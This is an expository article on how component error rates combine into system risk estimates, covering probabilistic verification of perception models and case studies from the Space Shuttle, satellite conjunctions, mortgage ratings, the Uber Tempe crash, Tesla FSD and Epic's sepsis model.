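A chain of this kind gives every point in a band the same error rate. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, point out that this can make the result too optimistic, even with unlimited data. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians at 20 metres and 10% at 30 metres. A test with distances spread evenly over the band might give a miss rate of 6%, but if the car always has to decide near 30 metres, the rate it faces is about 10%.

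One approach uses an interval Markov decision process, a model that gives each probability a range. Confidence intervals cover the uncertainty from limited data, and a regression estimates how much the detection rate varies within each band. The model is provably conservative with high probability. It was also conservative in tests on emergency braking, including one with the object detector YOLO11 in a driving simulator, while simpler models were not.

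With TaxiNet's counts, the 95% range for the probability of reading a straight aircraft correctly is about 0.664 to 0.686. The checking program looks for the values within the ranges that make the system least safe, and it may choose different values at each step. The result therefore also covers errors that depend on each other, as long as the probability of each error, given everything that has happened so far, stays within its range. A dark trip breaks this condition because in the dark the network read a straight aircraft as pointing left more often than it read it correctly, and the range for that mistake is only 0.293 to 0.315.

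### Does the model still hold somewhere else?

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a check for new environments. They first build an interval model from data and calculate its worst-case safety. This gives a guarantee with one probability inside another:

with confidence 1 − α, P(safe run) ≥ 1 − β

Here α is the accepted chance that the ranges estimated from the data miss the true probabilities, and β is the highest failure probability that those ranges allow.

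They then collect runs in the new environment. For each state, they start from a uniform belief about the error probabilities and update it with the new counts. They draw many sets of probabilities from the updated belief and record the share that falls within the old ranges. If that share is 1 − γ for the whole model, the old safety guarantee also holds in the new environment with confidence 1 − γ.

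An analyst who needs a single number can add β and γ. The ranges no longer hold with probability γ, and if they do hold, the system fails with probability at most β, so the total failure probability is at most β + γ. A target of one in a million therefore requires γ to be below one in a million too.

The published results are far from that. In the first test, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint that it could locate only roughly. The model divided the area into 576 squares, with 200 position estimates for each. In the original environment, the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs, but the model guaranteed a success rate of only 58%. The check gave confidences of 65% to 78%, although nothing had changed. Even with the highest of these, β + γ is about 0.64.

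The check did separate familiar conditions from very different ones. In ten shifted environments, where the agent succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs, the confidence was always 0. But Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not clearly label them as inside or outside the model. An engineer would most want the check's help with those smaller shifts, since a system that fails half the time is easy to notice without it.

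Much of the caution comes from the size of the squares. In a separate comparison, shrinking their sides from 1.0 to 0.75 raised the guaranteed success rate from 4% to 70%. The second test used camera images of a car that has to climb a hill. The model guaranteed success with a probability of 99.91% from two starting points, where the car was already well up the hill and moving at or near top speed.

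The confidence figures have another weakness. The check produces one confidence for each state, and Peper and colleagues report the median because a few states with little data would otherwise lower the overall figure too much. But the median can stay at 78% even if nearly half the states have a confidence of 0, and one of those could be the state just before a collision. The paper's theorem applies to the most conservative version of the method, not to the median.

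Confidence in the whole model is lower than the lowest confidence for any single state, because the guarantee requires the probabilities in all states to lie within their ranges at once. The method updates each state separately, so the overall confidence is the product of the states' confidences. With 576 states at 99.9% each, it is only 56%. An engineer could check only the states that the system is likely to visit and that matter for safety, and Peper and colleagues suggest something similar for future work.

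### Counting whole runs

Dependence between steps matters less if each run counts as one observation. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) treats the network's output as the true value plus an error. It uses conformal prediction to find limits that the error stays within for an entire run with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Software then works out every position the system could reach with errors inside those limits. If none of these positions is unsafe, a new run under the same conditions is safe with at least that probability.

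The older method sets a limit for each step and divides the permitted failure probability among the steps, so it needs a lot of data. For a 5% failure probability over 100 steps, each step may fail only 0.05% of the time, so setting the limits takes at least 1,999 calibration runs. A single limit for whole runs can be set with 19 calibration runs, although a limit based on so few would be loose.

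Geng and colleagues also let the limits vary with the system's state because, for example, images may blur at high speed. On a simulated hill-climbing car and a small racing car with lidar, these limits gave tighter results than limits that vary only with time.

Another approach replaces the camera with a learned model that generates observations. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses software to bound every observation such a model can produce from a given set of states, and then every action the controller can take in response. The proof applies to the real system only if the learned model covers what the real camera would show. Geng and colleagues consider it an open question whether models of this kind do.

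### One error rate for a fault tree

Some analyses treat the classifier as a basic event and need only a single figure for it. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, define this figure as the network's error rate under the operational profile, which they equate with the probability of failure on demand in conventional safety standards. They start with limited prior confidence in the network and update it as the system operates, assuming the least favourable prior that fits what is known. The method assumes that demands are independent and the profile is constant, and they list justifying these assumptions as an open challenge.

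*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* gives a way to estimate the figure before use. It divides the possible inputs into small cells and calculates

error rate = Σ (share of use in cell i) × (error rate in cell i)

The shares come from a smoothed estimate of how often each kind of input occurs. The method finds the error rate in a cell by testing many slightly altered inputs and counting the wrong answers. An ordinary test can miss these errors, because a network can classify one image correctly and get a nearly identical one wrong.

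The paper tests the method on three artificial datasets of points in a square:

| Dataset | Error on test data | Estimate, all cells equal | Estimate, weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, weighting inputs by how often they occur in use raises the estimate by more than half, because inputs are most common near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes.

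For the sparse data, the estimate's 97.5% upper limit is also 0.83%, about a tenth of the error on the test data. An engineer who put 0.83% into a fault tree could therefore understate the risk tenfold. One likely reason for the gap is that the method labels cells with no data by a majority vote of the network's own answers. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method counts every answer there as correct. The gap is smallest for the dense data, which fits this explanation.

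Images have too many possible cells to check them all, so the method compresses each image to a few numbers (eight in the case study of a simulated underwater vehicle), estimates the profile from those, and tests a random sample of cells. The results also show that a more robust network is not always more reliable. Training on deliberately altered images lowered the estimated error rate for the underwater vehicle. But for a ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs, the same kind of training cut the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the estimates suggested that this could make it less reliable overall.

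To connect classifier errors to vehicle failures, the researchers traced the flow of data between components and asked what would happen if a value were missing, late or wrong. A wrong label passed from the object detector to the path planner can lead to erratic navigation, an unsafe distance from a pipeline or cable, or a collision. Each such chain of events becomes a path in the fault tree. They suggest basing the target for the top event on how well human divers and remote operators do the same work, but there is little historical data on their performance. The vehicle must also locate objects, detect them in time and track them, and the paper leaves the reliability of these functions to future work.

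## Which composed risk estimates have misled the people who relied on them?

Risk estimates built from component figures misled people before machine learning was used to produce those figures. Examples without machine learning include NASA's figures for the Space Shuttle, the collision probabilities that satellite operators calculate, and the ratings of mortgage securities before 2008. The arithmetic was mostly sound in each case, but the Shuttle studies used a bad input, the mortgage ratings assumed too little dependence between defaults, and satellite operators can misread a collision probability even when its inputs are right.

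### The Space Shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, after a seal failed in one of its solid rocket boosters. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official accident report, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on one flight. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean losing one shuttle, on average, in nearly 300 years of daily launches.

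*Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) describes a few small risk studies done before the accident. NASA required the analysts to supplement the limited flight data with the opinions of its own experts, who put the chance of a booster failing at the same 1 in 100,000 per flight, without any formal analysis. On that basis, the studies estimated the chance of losing the shuttle and crew at one in several thousand.

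These failures combine through an OR gate because a failure in either booster, or in many other parts, can destroy the vehicle. Suppose the calculated total was 1 in 5,000, or 0.0002. Two boosters at 0.00001 each contribute only a tenth of that. If each booster really fails once in 100 flights, the two contribute about 0.02 and the total becomes about 1 in 50. The wrong booster figure alone makes the calculated total a hundred times too low, however accurate the other figures are.

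Better data on boosters existed. Feynman cites a safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 might be fair for mature designs and 1 in 100 attainable with special care, but not 1 in 1,000. Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that one study started from a launch failure rate of about 1 in 40, then assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, as an "engineering judgment". The Air Force objected that the study had gathered failure data and then disregarded it, apparently on its sponsor's instructions. An internal analysis at NASA's Johnson Space Center used an even lower figure, 1 in 100,000.

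Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied just as widely. Management again said 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made a rough estimate from test records, which showed about 16 serious failures in about 250,000 seconds of operation, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new kind of failure. A mission takes about 500 seconds, so his guess implies a failure rate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting any known but unsolved problems.

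A vehicle can hardly be as reliable as managers claimed unless its parts are far more reliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice* used a reported count of 1,232 parts that could each end a mission by failing. If each part fails once in 100,000 flights, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails on a flight is 1.22%. To bring that chance down to 1 in 100,000, each part would have to fail no more than about once in 123 million flights.

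Other safety calculations depended on NASA's view of how the shuttle could fail. The Galileo space probe, which carried plutonium generators, was to fly on a shuttle. According to GE Astro Space's *Final Safety Analysis Report for the Galileo Mission* (1988), the safety evaluation completed before the Challenger accident used failure modes and accident conditions supplied by NASA. NASA reassessed them after the accident, and the evaluation had to be redone. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that a later study for Galileo gave a median shuttle failure probability of 1 in 78 but still found the plutonium risk to the public low.

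### What the early flights could show

The space shuttle's 24 flights without a loss before Challenger were weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, the loss rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 8, at 95% confidence. Damage on earlier flights was more informative, because hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a statistical analysis showing that the near misses before Challenger could have indicated a much higher risk.

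NASA later used its full risk model to estimate what the danger had been on each flight. The table compares those results with earlier figures, most of them collected by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*:

| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|
| 1982 study, engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
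| 1983 study, using more failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| Managers, as Feynman reported | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, as Feynman reported | about 1 in 100 |
| 1995, first in-house risk assessment | 1 in 131 |
| 2003 to 2010, full risk assessments | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Retrospective estimate for the first flight | 1 in 12 |

Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a newspaper account of the retrospective study that gives slightly higher risks of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. If those are right, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was only about 7%. Shuttles flew 135 missions in total and two were lost, a rate of about 1 in 68.

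Even the engineers' figure was probably too low for the early flights. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the real risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given at the time. They attribute the gap to risks that engineers knew about but underrated. Engineers knew that the seals could fail in the cold and that foam from the external fuel tank could damage the orbiter, as it did when Columbia was lost in 2003. Both accidents involved one part damaging another, a kind of failure that tests of separate subsystems tend to miss. Paté-Cornell and Dillon note that responsibility was also split, with one NASA centre managing the tank and another managing the heat-shield tiles that its debris could hit.

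The first full risk assessment of American nuclear reactors predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents worldwide in 15,080 reactor-years, about four times the predicted rate. With so few accidents, the ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the prediction had been exactly right, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more.

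### In defence of the Shuttle managers

NASA officials argued at the time that the record of uncrewed rockets did not apply to a vehicle designed to carry people. Extra inspection should reduce failures, but Feynman had allowed for that and still put the risk at about 1 in 100 at best. In 2011 the programme manager John Shannon said there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. That is a reasonable defence for missing the figure of 1 in 10, but a poor one for claiming 1 in 100,000, given the booster record and the 1983 estimate of 1 in 35.

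Jones also discusses the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who concluded that managers had followed the rules and believed the risk was acceptable. She blamed the organisation's gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal. Her account concerns the managers' honesty more than the risk estimate itself, but it also helps explain why flying more did not correct the mistake. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

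The Apollo forecast that discouraged NASA from using numerical risk analysis put the chance of success below 5%, which overstated the risk. Paté-Cornell and Dillon explain that analysts had combined deliberately pessimistic component figures. A cautious figure is sensible when engineers check a single part, but the caution accumulates when analysts combine hundreds of such figures.

### Satellite collision warnings

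Before two satellites pass close to each other, operators calculate the probability of a collision to decide whether to move one of them. They use each satellite's estimated path and the uncertainty in that estimate. If the errors in the two positions are unrelated, their variances add, so uncertainties of 60 and 80 metres combine into 100 metres. The analyst calculates how much of the resulting bell-shaped distribution falls within the combined radius of the two objects.

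Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, examine a flaw in this number called probability dilution. Beyond a certain point, poorer tracking data make the calculated probability of collision go down. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction and much larger than the satellites, the probability is approximately

P(collision) ≈ R² / (2S²) × e^(−D² / (2S²))

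where R is the combined radius, S is the standard deviation of the position error and D is the estimated miss distance. Increasing S has two effects. The exponential term rises, because the estimated miss is now fewer standard deviations from a hit. The first term falls, because the satellites are a smaller target within a wider spread of possible positions. Once S exceeds about 0.7 times D, the second effect is the larger.

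NASA's conjunction assessment team treats a pass as high risk if the calculated probability exceeds 0.00044, or 440 in a million. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, the middle column below gives the calculated probability when the estimated miss distance is 100 metres. The last column uses Balch and colleagues' method to show how often the team's threshold would flag two objects that are really heading for a direct hit:

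| Position uncertainty | Calculated probability, per million | Direct hits flagged as high risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 7 | 98% |
| 50 m | 680 | 91% |
| 71 m | 920 | 82% |
| 100 m | 760 | 65% |
| 200 m | 280 | 0% |
| 1,000 m | 12 | 0% |

The probability is low in the first row because the data show that the satellites will almost certainly miss each other, and low in the last row because the data show very little. An operator who sees only the two probabilities, 7 and 12 in a million, cannot tell these situations apart.

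The zeros occur because the calculated probability cannot exceed about R² / (2S²), even if the best estimate is a direct hit. When S is ten times R, the analyst will be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, whatever the tracking data show. When S is more than about 34 times R, or 170 metres here, no result can reach the high-risk threshold. Balch and colleagues note that uncertainties of hundreds of metres are usual, and that they can grow to kilometres for predictions made more than a week ahead.

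Lowering the threshold only partly helps. For a direct hit, the share of collisions missed is roughly the threshold divided by the highest probability the calculation can produce. With a threshold of 0.00044 and an uncertainty of 100 metres, this share is 0.00044 / 0.00125, or 35%. The same threshold gives a different miss rate for each pass, so an operator who wants a constant miss rate needs a new threshold each time.

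### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to using probability to describe a fixed but unknown fact. If a faulty thruster pushed a satellite in a random direction, a larger push would make a collision less likely. Poor tracking changes only the estimate, not the satellite's path. But probabilities have to add up to 1, so any probability the analyst takes from "collision" goes to "no collision", even when the data support neither.

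Their false confidence theorem generalises this. For an unknown quantity with true value θ, and for any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a false statement A such that

P(the analysis gives A a probability of at least 1 − α) ≥ p

The outer probability refers to repeating the measurement with new random errors. With α = 0.01 and p = 0.99, for example, there is always some false statement that gets a probability of at least 99% in at least 99% of repetitions. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the calculated distribution puts hardly any probability inside it. The statement "the true value is outside this region" is false but almost always gets a high probability. Such a region still exists with more data, although it is smaller.

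The theorem guarantees that such statements exist, but they may be of no practical interest, and Balch and colleagues say analysts must check each case. The theorem matters in satellite tracking because "the satellites will miss" is such a statement whenever the uncertainty is large compared with the satellites. Balch and colleagues base their argument on this mathematics and on calculated detection rates, not on a record of actual collisions.

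### Replies from the people who use the number

NASA's analysts accept much of the criticism. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman call dilution a known deficiency that can produce a false sense of safety, but note that practitioners widely accept the probability of collision as their main measure. A low probability can arise when the positions are well known or when they are poorly known, and Hejduk and Snow, in *CA Risk Assessment for “Dilution Region” Events*, regard it as good evidence of safety only in the first case. NASA's team also uses the probability more as a test score than as a literal risk. Balch and colleagues describe how the team sets thresholds from past close passes.

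A stronger defence rests on calibration. Suppose that true miss distances are spread evenly over a wide area. Of a million passes with an estimated miss of 100 metres and an uncertainty of 1,000 metres, about 12 would then end in a collision. The calculated probability is calibrated, and summing it over many passes gives the right expected number of collisions. Balch and colleagues concede in a footnote that a probability derived from such a real population of cases could arguably count as an ordinary frequency. But the threshold would flag none of the 12 collisions, so its miss rate would be 100% even though the probability is perfectly calibrated, as with the detector that always reports an empty road.

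The critics would instead judge the method by how often it fails to detect a collision. Balch and colleagues propose drawing a region of uncertainty around each satellite and moving one of them if the regions overlap, which caps the risk of an undetected collision at a chosen level. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025) describes another approach, testing hypotheses about the miss distance directly. Under several of these proposals, a pass is presumed dangerous until the data show otherwise.

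That presumption produces many false alarms. To catch 95% of direct hits when the uncertainty is 1,000 metres, an operator has to flag every pass with an estimated miss distance below about 2,450 metres. If true miss distances are spread evenly, only about 1 in 250,000 of the flagged passes would be a collision. Satellites carry limited fuel, so operators cannot act on every alarm, and only better tracking can reduce both false alarms and missed collisions. In *Satellite Conjunction “Probability,” “Possibility,” and “Plausibility”*, Hejduk and Snow sort the rival methods into three families so that operators can choose among them.

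### Mortgage securities before 2008

Banks in the early 2000s pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the payments in layers. The lowest layer took the first losses, and the top layer lost money only if a large share of borrowers defaulted. Rating agencies gave many top layers their best grade, AAA. To rate a layer, they needed a default probability for each loan or bond in the pool, an estimate of the loss from a default, and an assumption about how much defaults would coincide.

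A common way to combine these inputs was the Gaussian copula, which the mathematician David Li applied to defaults in a paper in 2000. In its simplest form, each loan has a hidden value

X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M stands for conditions that all borrowers share, such as house prices, and Z for the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard bell curve. A loan defaults if its hidden value X falls below a cutoff, which the analyst sets to match the loan's default probability. The correlation ρ between the loans' hidden values measures how much the shared conditions matter, and it is higher than the correlation between the defaults themselves. An analyst can change ρ without changing any loan's default probability, so checking the loans one by one cannot reveal a wrong ρ.

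Take a very large pool with a top layer that loses money if more than 20% of the loans default. The probability of that depends on ρ as follows:

| ρ | If each loan defaults with probability 5% | If each loan defaults with probability 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.011% | 2.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.37% | 6.3% |
| 0.20 | 2.3% | 12% |
| 0.30 | 4.3% | 15% |

Throughout the middle column, every loan has the right default probability, but raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.30 makes a loss in the top layer almost 400 times as likely. Nobody could have determined the right ρ from records of years when house prices were rising, because those records contained few cases of many borrowers getting into trouble at once.

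Banks then bought middle layers from many pools, combined them into a new pool called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and sold layers of that. Suppose a middle layer fails if more than 10% of its loans default. With ρ at 0.05 and a default probability of 5%, this happens with probability 3.8%. If 100 such layers failed independently, the chance of more than 20 failing would be about 1 in 5 billion. But in a large pool the borrowers' individual luck averages out, so whether the layer fails depends almost entirely on M. If all the pools depend on the same national housing market, the 100 layers fail together, and the chance of more than 20 failing is 3.8%. Rating agencies assumed some correlation, so their figures lay between these extremes.

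Investors, many of whom had little information beyond the ratings, bought the top layers as nearly risk-free investments. House prices then fell across the United States. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that the agency Standard & Poor's gave CDOs with its top rating a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years, and that about 28% of them defaulted. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Downgraded securities don't always default, so the 83% figure is weaker evidence of losses than the 28% figure.

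Some people think the formula gets too much of the blame. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed people who worked with it and reported in 2014 that many specialists in banks knew its weaknesses and used it partly because everyone else did. MacKenzie had argued in 2011 that the way the agencies divided the work mattered a great deal. One group rated the mortgage bonds, and another used those ratings as inputs when it rated the CDOs, so an error by the first group could pass straight into the second group's calculation. The table above also supports the view that correlation was only part of the problem. If lax lending doubled the default probability from 5% to 10%, the risk to the top layer would rise from 0.011% to 2.0% with ρ still at 0.05.

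### Where the errors came in

In all three cases, a lack of evidence could make the calculated risk smaller. Shuttle managers treated 24 safe flights as proof of reliability, poor tracking lowers the calculated probability of collision, and years without a housing crash made defaults look unrelated. A low estimate from such a calculation may therefore reflect missing data as easily as real safety.

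Better component figures would have helped some of these estimates much more than others. Using the boosters' actual record would have put the Shuttle estimate at around 1 in 50, still too low but close enough to change decisions. An allowance for risks missing from the model could have made up some of the difference. For the mortgage securities, the estimated risk to the top layer could have been hundreds of times too low even with perfect default probabilities. The satellite calculation can fail to warn an operator of a collision even when every input is right and its results are calibrated over many passes.

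Analysts could have found each problem without waiting for a disaster. They could have found the Shuttle problem by comparing one input with the launch record, and the mortgage ratings problem by rerunning the model with a higher correlation and changing nothing else. For satellites, Balch and colleagues simulated pairs of objects that were certain to collide and counted how often the calculated probability crossed the threshold.

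## How have the outputs of learned components misled the systems around them?

A learned component can mislead the system around it even if nobody uses its score in a risk calculation. Investigators and medical researchers have studied this in a test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility, and in a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. In all three, the system used the output directly to decide, for example, whether to brake or alert a doctor. These cases show which probabilities an analyst would have needed for a formal risk estimate, but they are not examples of a confidence score making such an estimate wrong.

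### A pedestrian without a stable label

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's own data.

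The software combined lidar, radar and camera data, labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted the object's path. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It also used the object's earlier positions, but whenever the label changed, it ignored those positions and treated the object as new.

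| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
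| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before it. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and had to build up to that gradually, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop from nearly 45 mph (72 km/h). It was more than 45 metres away when the software first predicted that the "bicycle" would travel along the next lane, but only about 22 metres away when the software identified the emergency.

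The failing link was between perception and path prediction. The repeated relabelling was a sign of uncertainty, but the software predicted each path from the latest label alone. An obvious remedy would be to keep a probability for every label and calculate

P(object enters the car's path) = Σ P(label) × P(object enters the car's path | label)

That alone might have changed little. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the predicted paths for "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" all stayed out of the car's way, so these terms would have added nothing, however well calibrated their weights. Only the "pedestrian" term could have contributed. But the software did not by default predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the movements of someone it had classified as a pedestrian throughout.

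The woman's earlier positions were better evidence than any label because they showed something moving steadily across the road. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

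### The layers behind the classifier

Even after a wrong prediction, other layers of protection could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to take over, but it didn't alert the operator during that second. Uber had added the delay because it worried about false alarms and needless extreme manoeuvres. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

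The car, a Volvo, also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

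The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. If emergencies were equally likely at any moment, and she always reacted too late when looking down, this safeguard would fail in at least a third of them. An analyst who assumed an attentive operator would have used a much smaller figure. The NTSB considers such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works. If so, the operator's reliability also depends on how well the software drives, and may fall as the software improves.

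The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber's group had no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The NTSB criticized Uber for not managing a foreseeable risk and did not describe any numerical estimate for the whole system.

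Such an estimate would have rested on little data. Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. By the rule of three, that many trips without a death would show only that the death rate was probably below 1 in 17,000 trips. This bound also assumes that conditions had not changed, but Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier. A fault tree built only from equipment failures would have missed the problem, because the software reported no sensor or system failure on the trip.

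### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Tesla began removing radar from the system in mid-2021, and FSD now relies entirely on cameras to see the road ahead. As part of that change, Tesla introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

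The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating this monitor in October 2024 after four reported crashes. It closed the first stage in March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), by which time the count had risen to nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

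NHTSA then moved the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. In the document opening that analysis, NHTSA (2026) estimated that 3,203,754 vehicles were affected. The defect is still an allegation.

The component suspected of failing is a monitor that shared the fault it was supposed to detect. FSD has only cameras to sense the road ahead, so the monitor presumably has to judge visibility from the same images in which FSD fails to find a vehicle. If the two tend to fail together, as the detector and monitor could in the snow example, multiplying their miss rates underestimates how often FSD misses a vehicle and gives no warning.

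In its letter *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for many of the figures an analyst would want, including the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, counts of correct and wrong results for two of the monitor's failsafe functions, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. The counts could show how often the monitor overlooks poor visibility, but not how often it does so when FSD has also missed a vehicle. Answers to NHTSA's questions about each crash would come closer to showing that, because they cover the alerts before the crash.

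NHTSA also asked how long the system takes to detect an obscured view and then alert the driver, and how long before each crash the last such alert came. A risk calculation has to count an alert half a second before impact as a miss, because it would leave the driver no time to act, even though a table of monitor results would count it as a correct detection.

False alarms may have influenced the trade-off, as in Uber's design. NHTSA asked which updates Tesla had made to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they had changed the rate of missed detections. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who has learned to rely on alerts may assume that the cameras have a clear view when there is no alert. Tesla's public statements could encourage this assumption. NHTSA cited, among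 other examples, a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

The case against Tesla also calls for caution. Drivers are supposed to supervise FSD at all times. The nine crashes do not show how often the monitor fails, because there is usually no crash to report when it warns a driver in time and the driver takes over. Tesla has updated the monitor, and told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, it announced that a new way of processing camera data had eliminated the problem with glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed that change or which cars had it. The count of nine may also be too low, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

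Neither the March document nor the July letter mentions a calculated crash risk for FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA asked Tesla what crash reduction it had expected from each change and what reduction followed, with answers due by 12 August. It also requested monthly mileage for each driving mode, which would provide a denominator for a crash rate. A rate for fog or glare would also require the miles driven in those conditions.

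### A sepsis score at a new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the health-records company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version had fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so it did not adapt to the patients at each hospital.

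In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially lower than Epic had reported; guessing would give 0.5. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, about two-thirds of the total.

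The benefit to the hospital was even smaller, because only 183 of those 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics from their doctors. The harm to be prevented is sepsis that both the doctor and the model miss, so a fault tree would join the two misses with an AND gate. The useful measure of the model is therefore how many of the doctors' misses it catches, which cannot be calculated from its overall hit rate.

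Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the findings. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. The failure therefore came from applying the score to a new population, with a definition of sepsis that did not match what the hospital wanted to predict.

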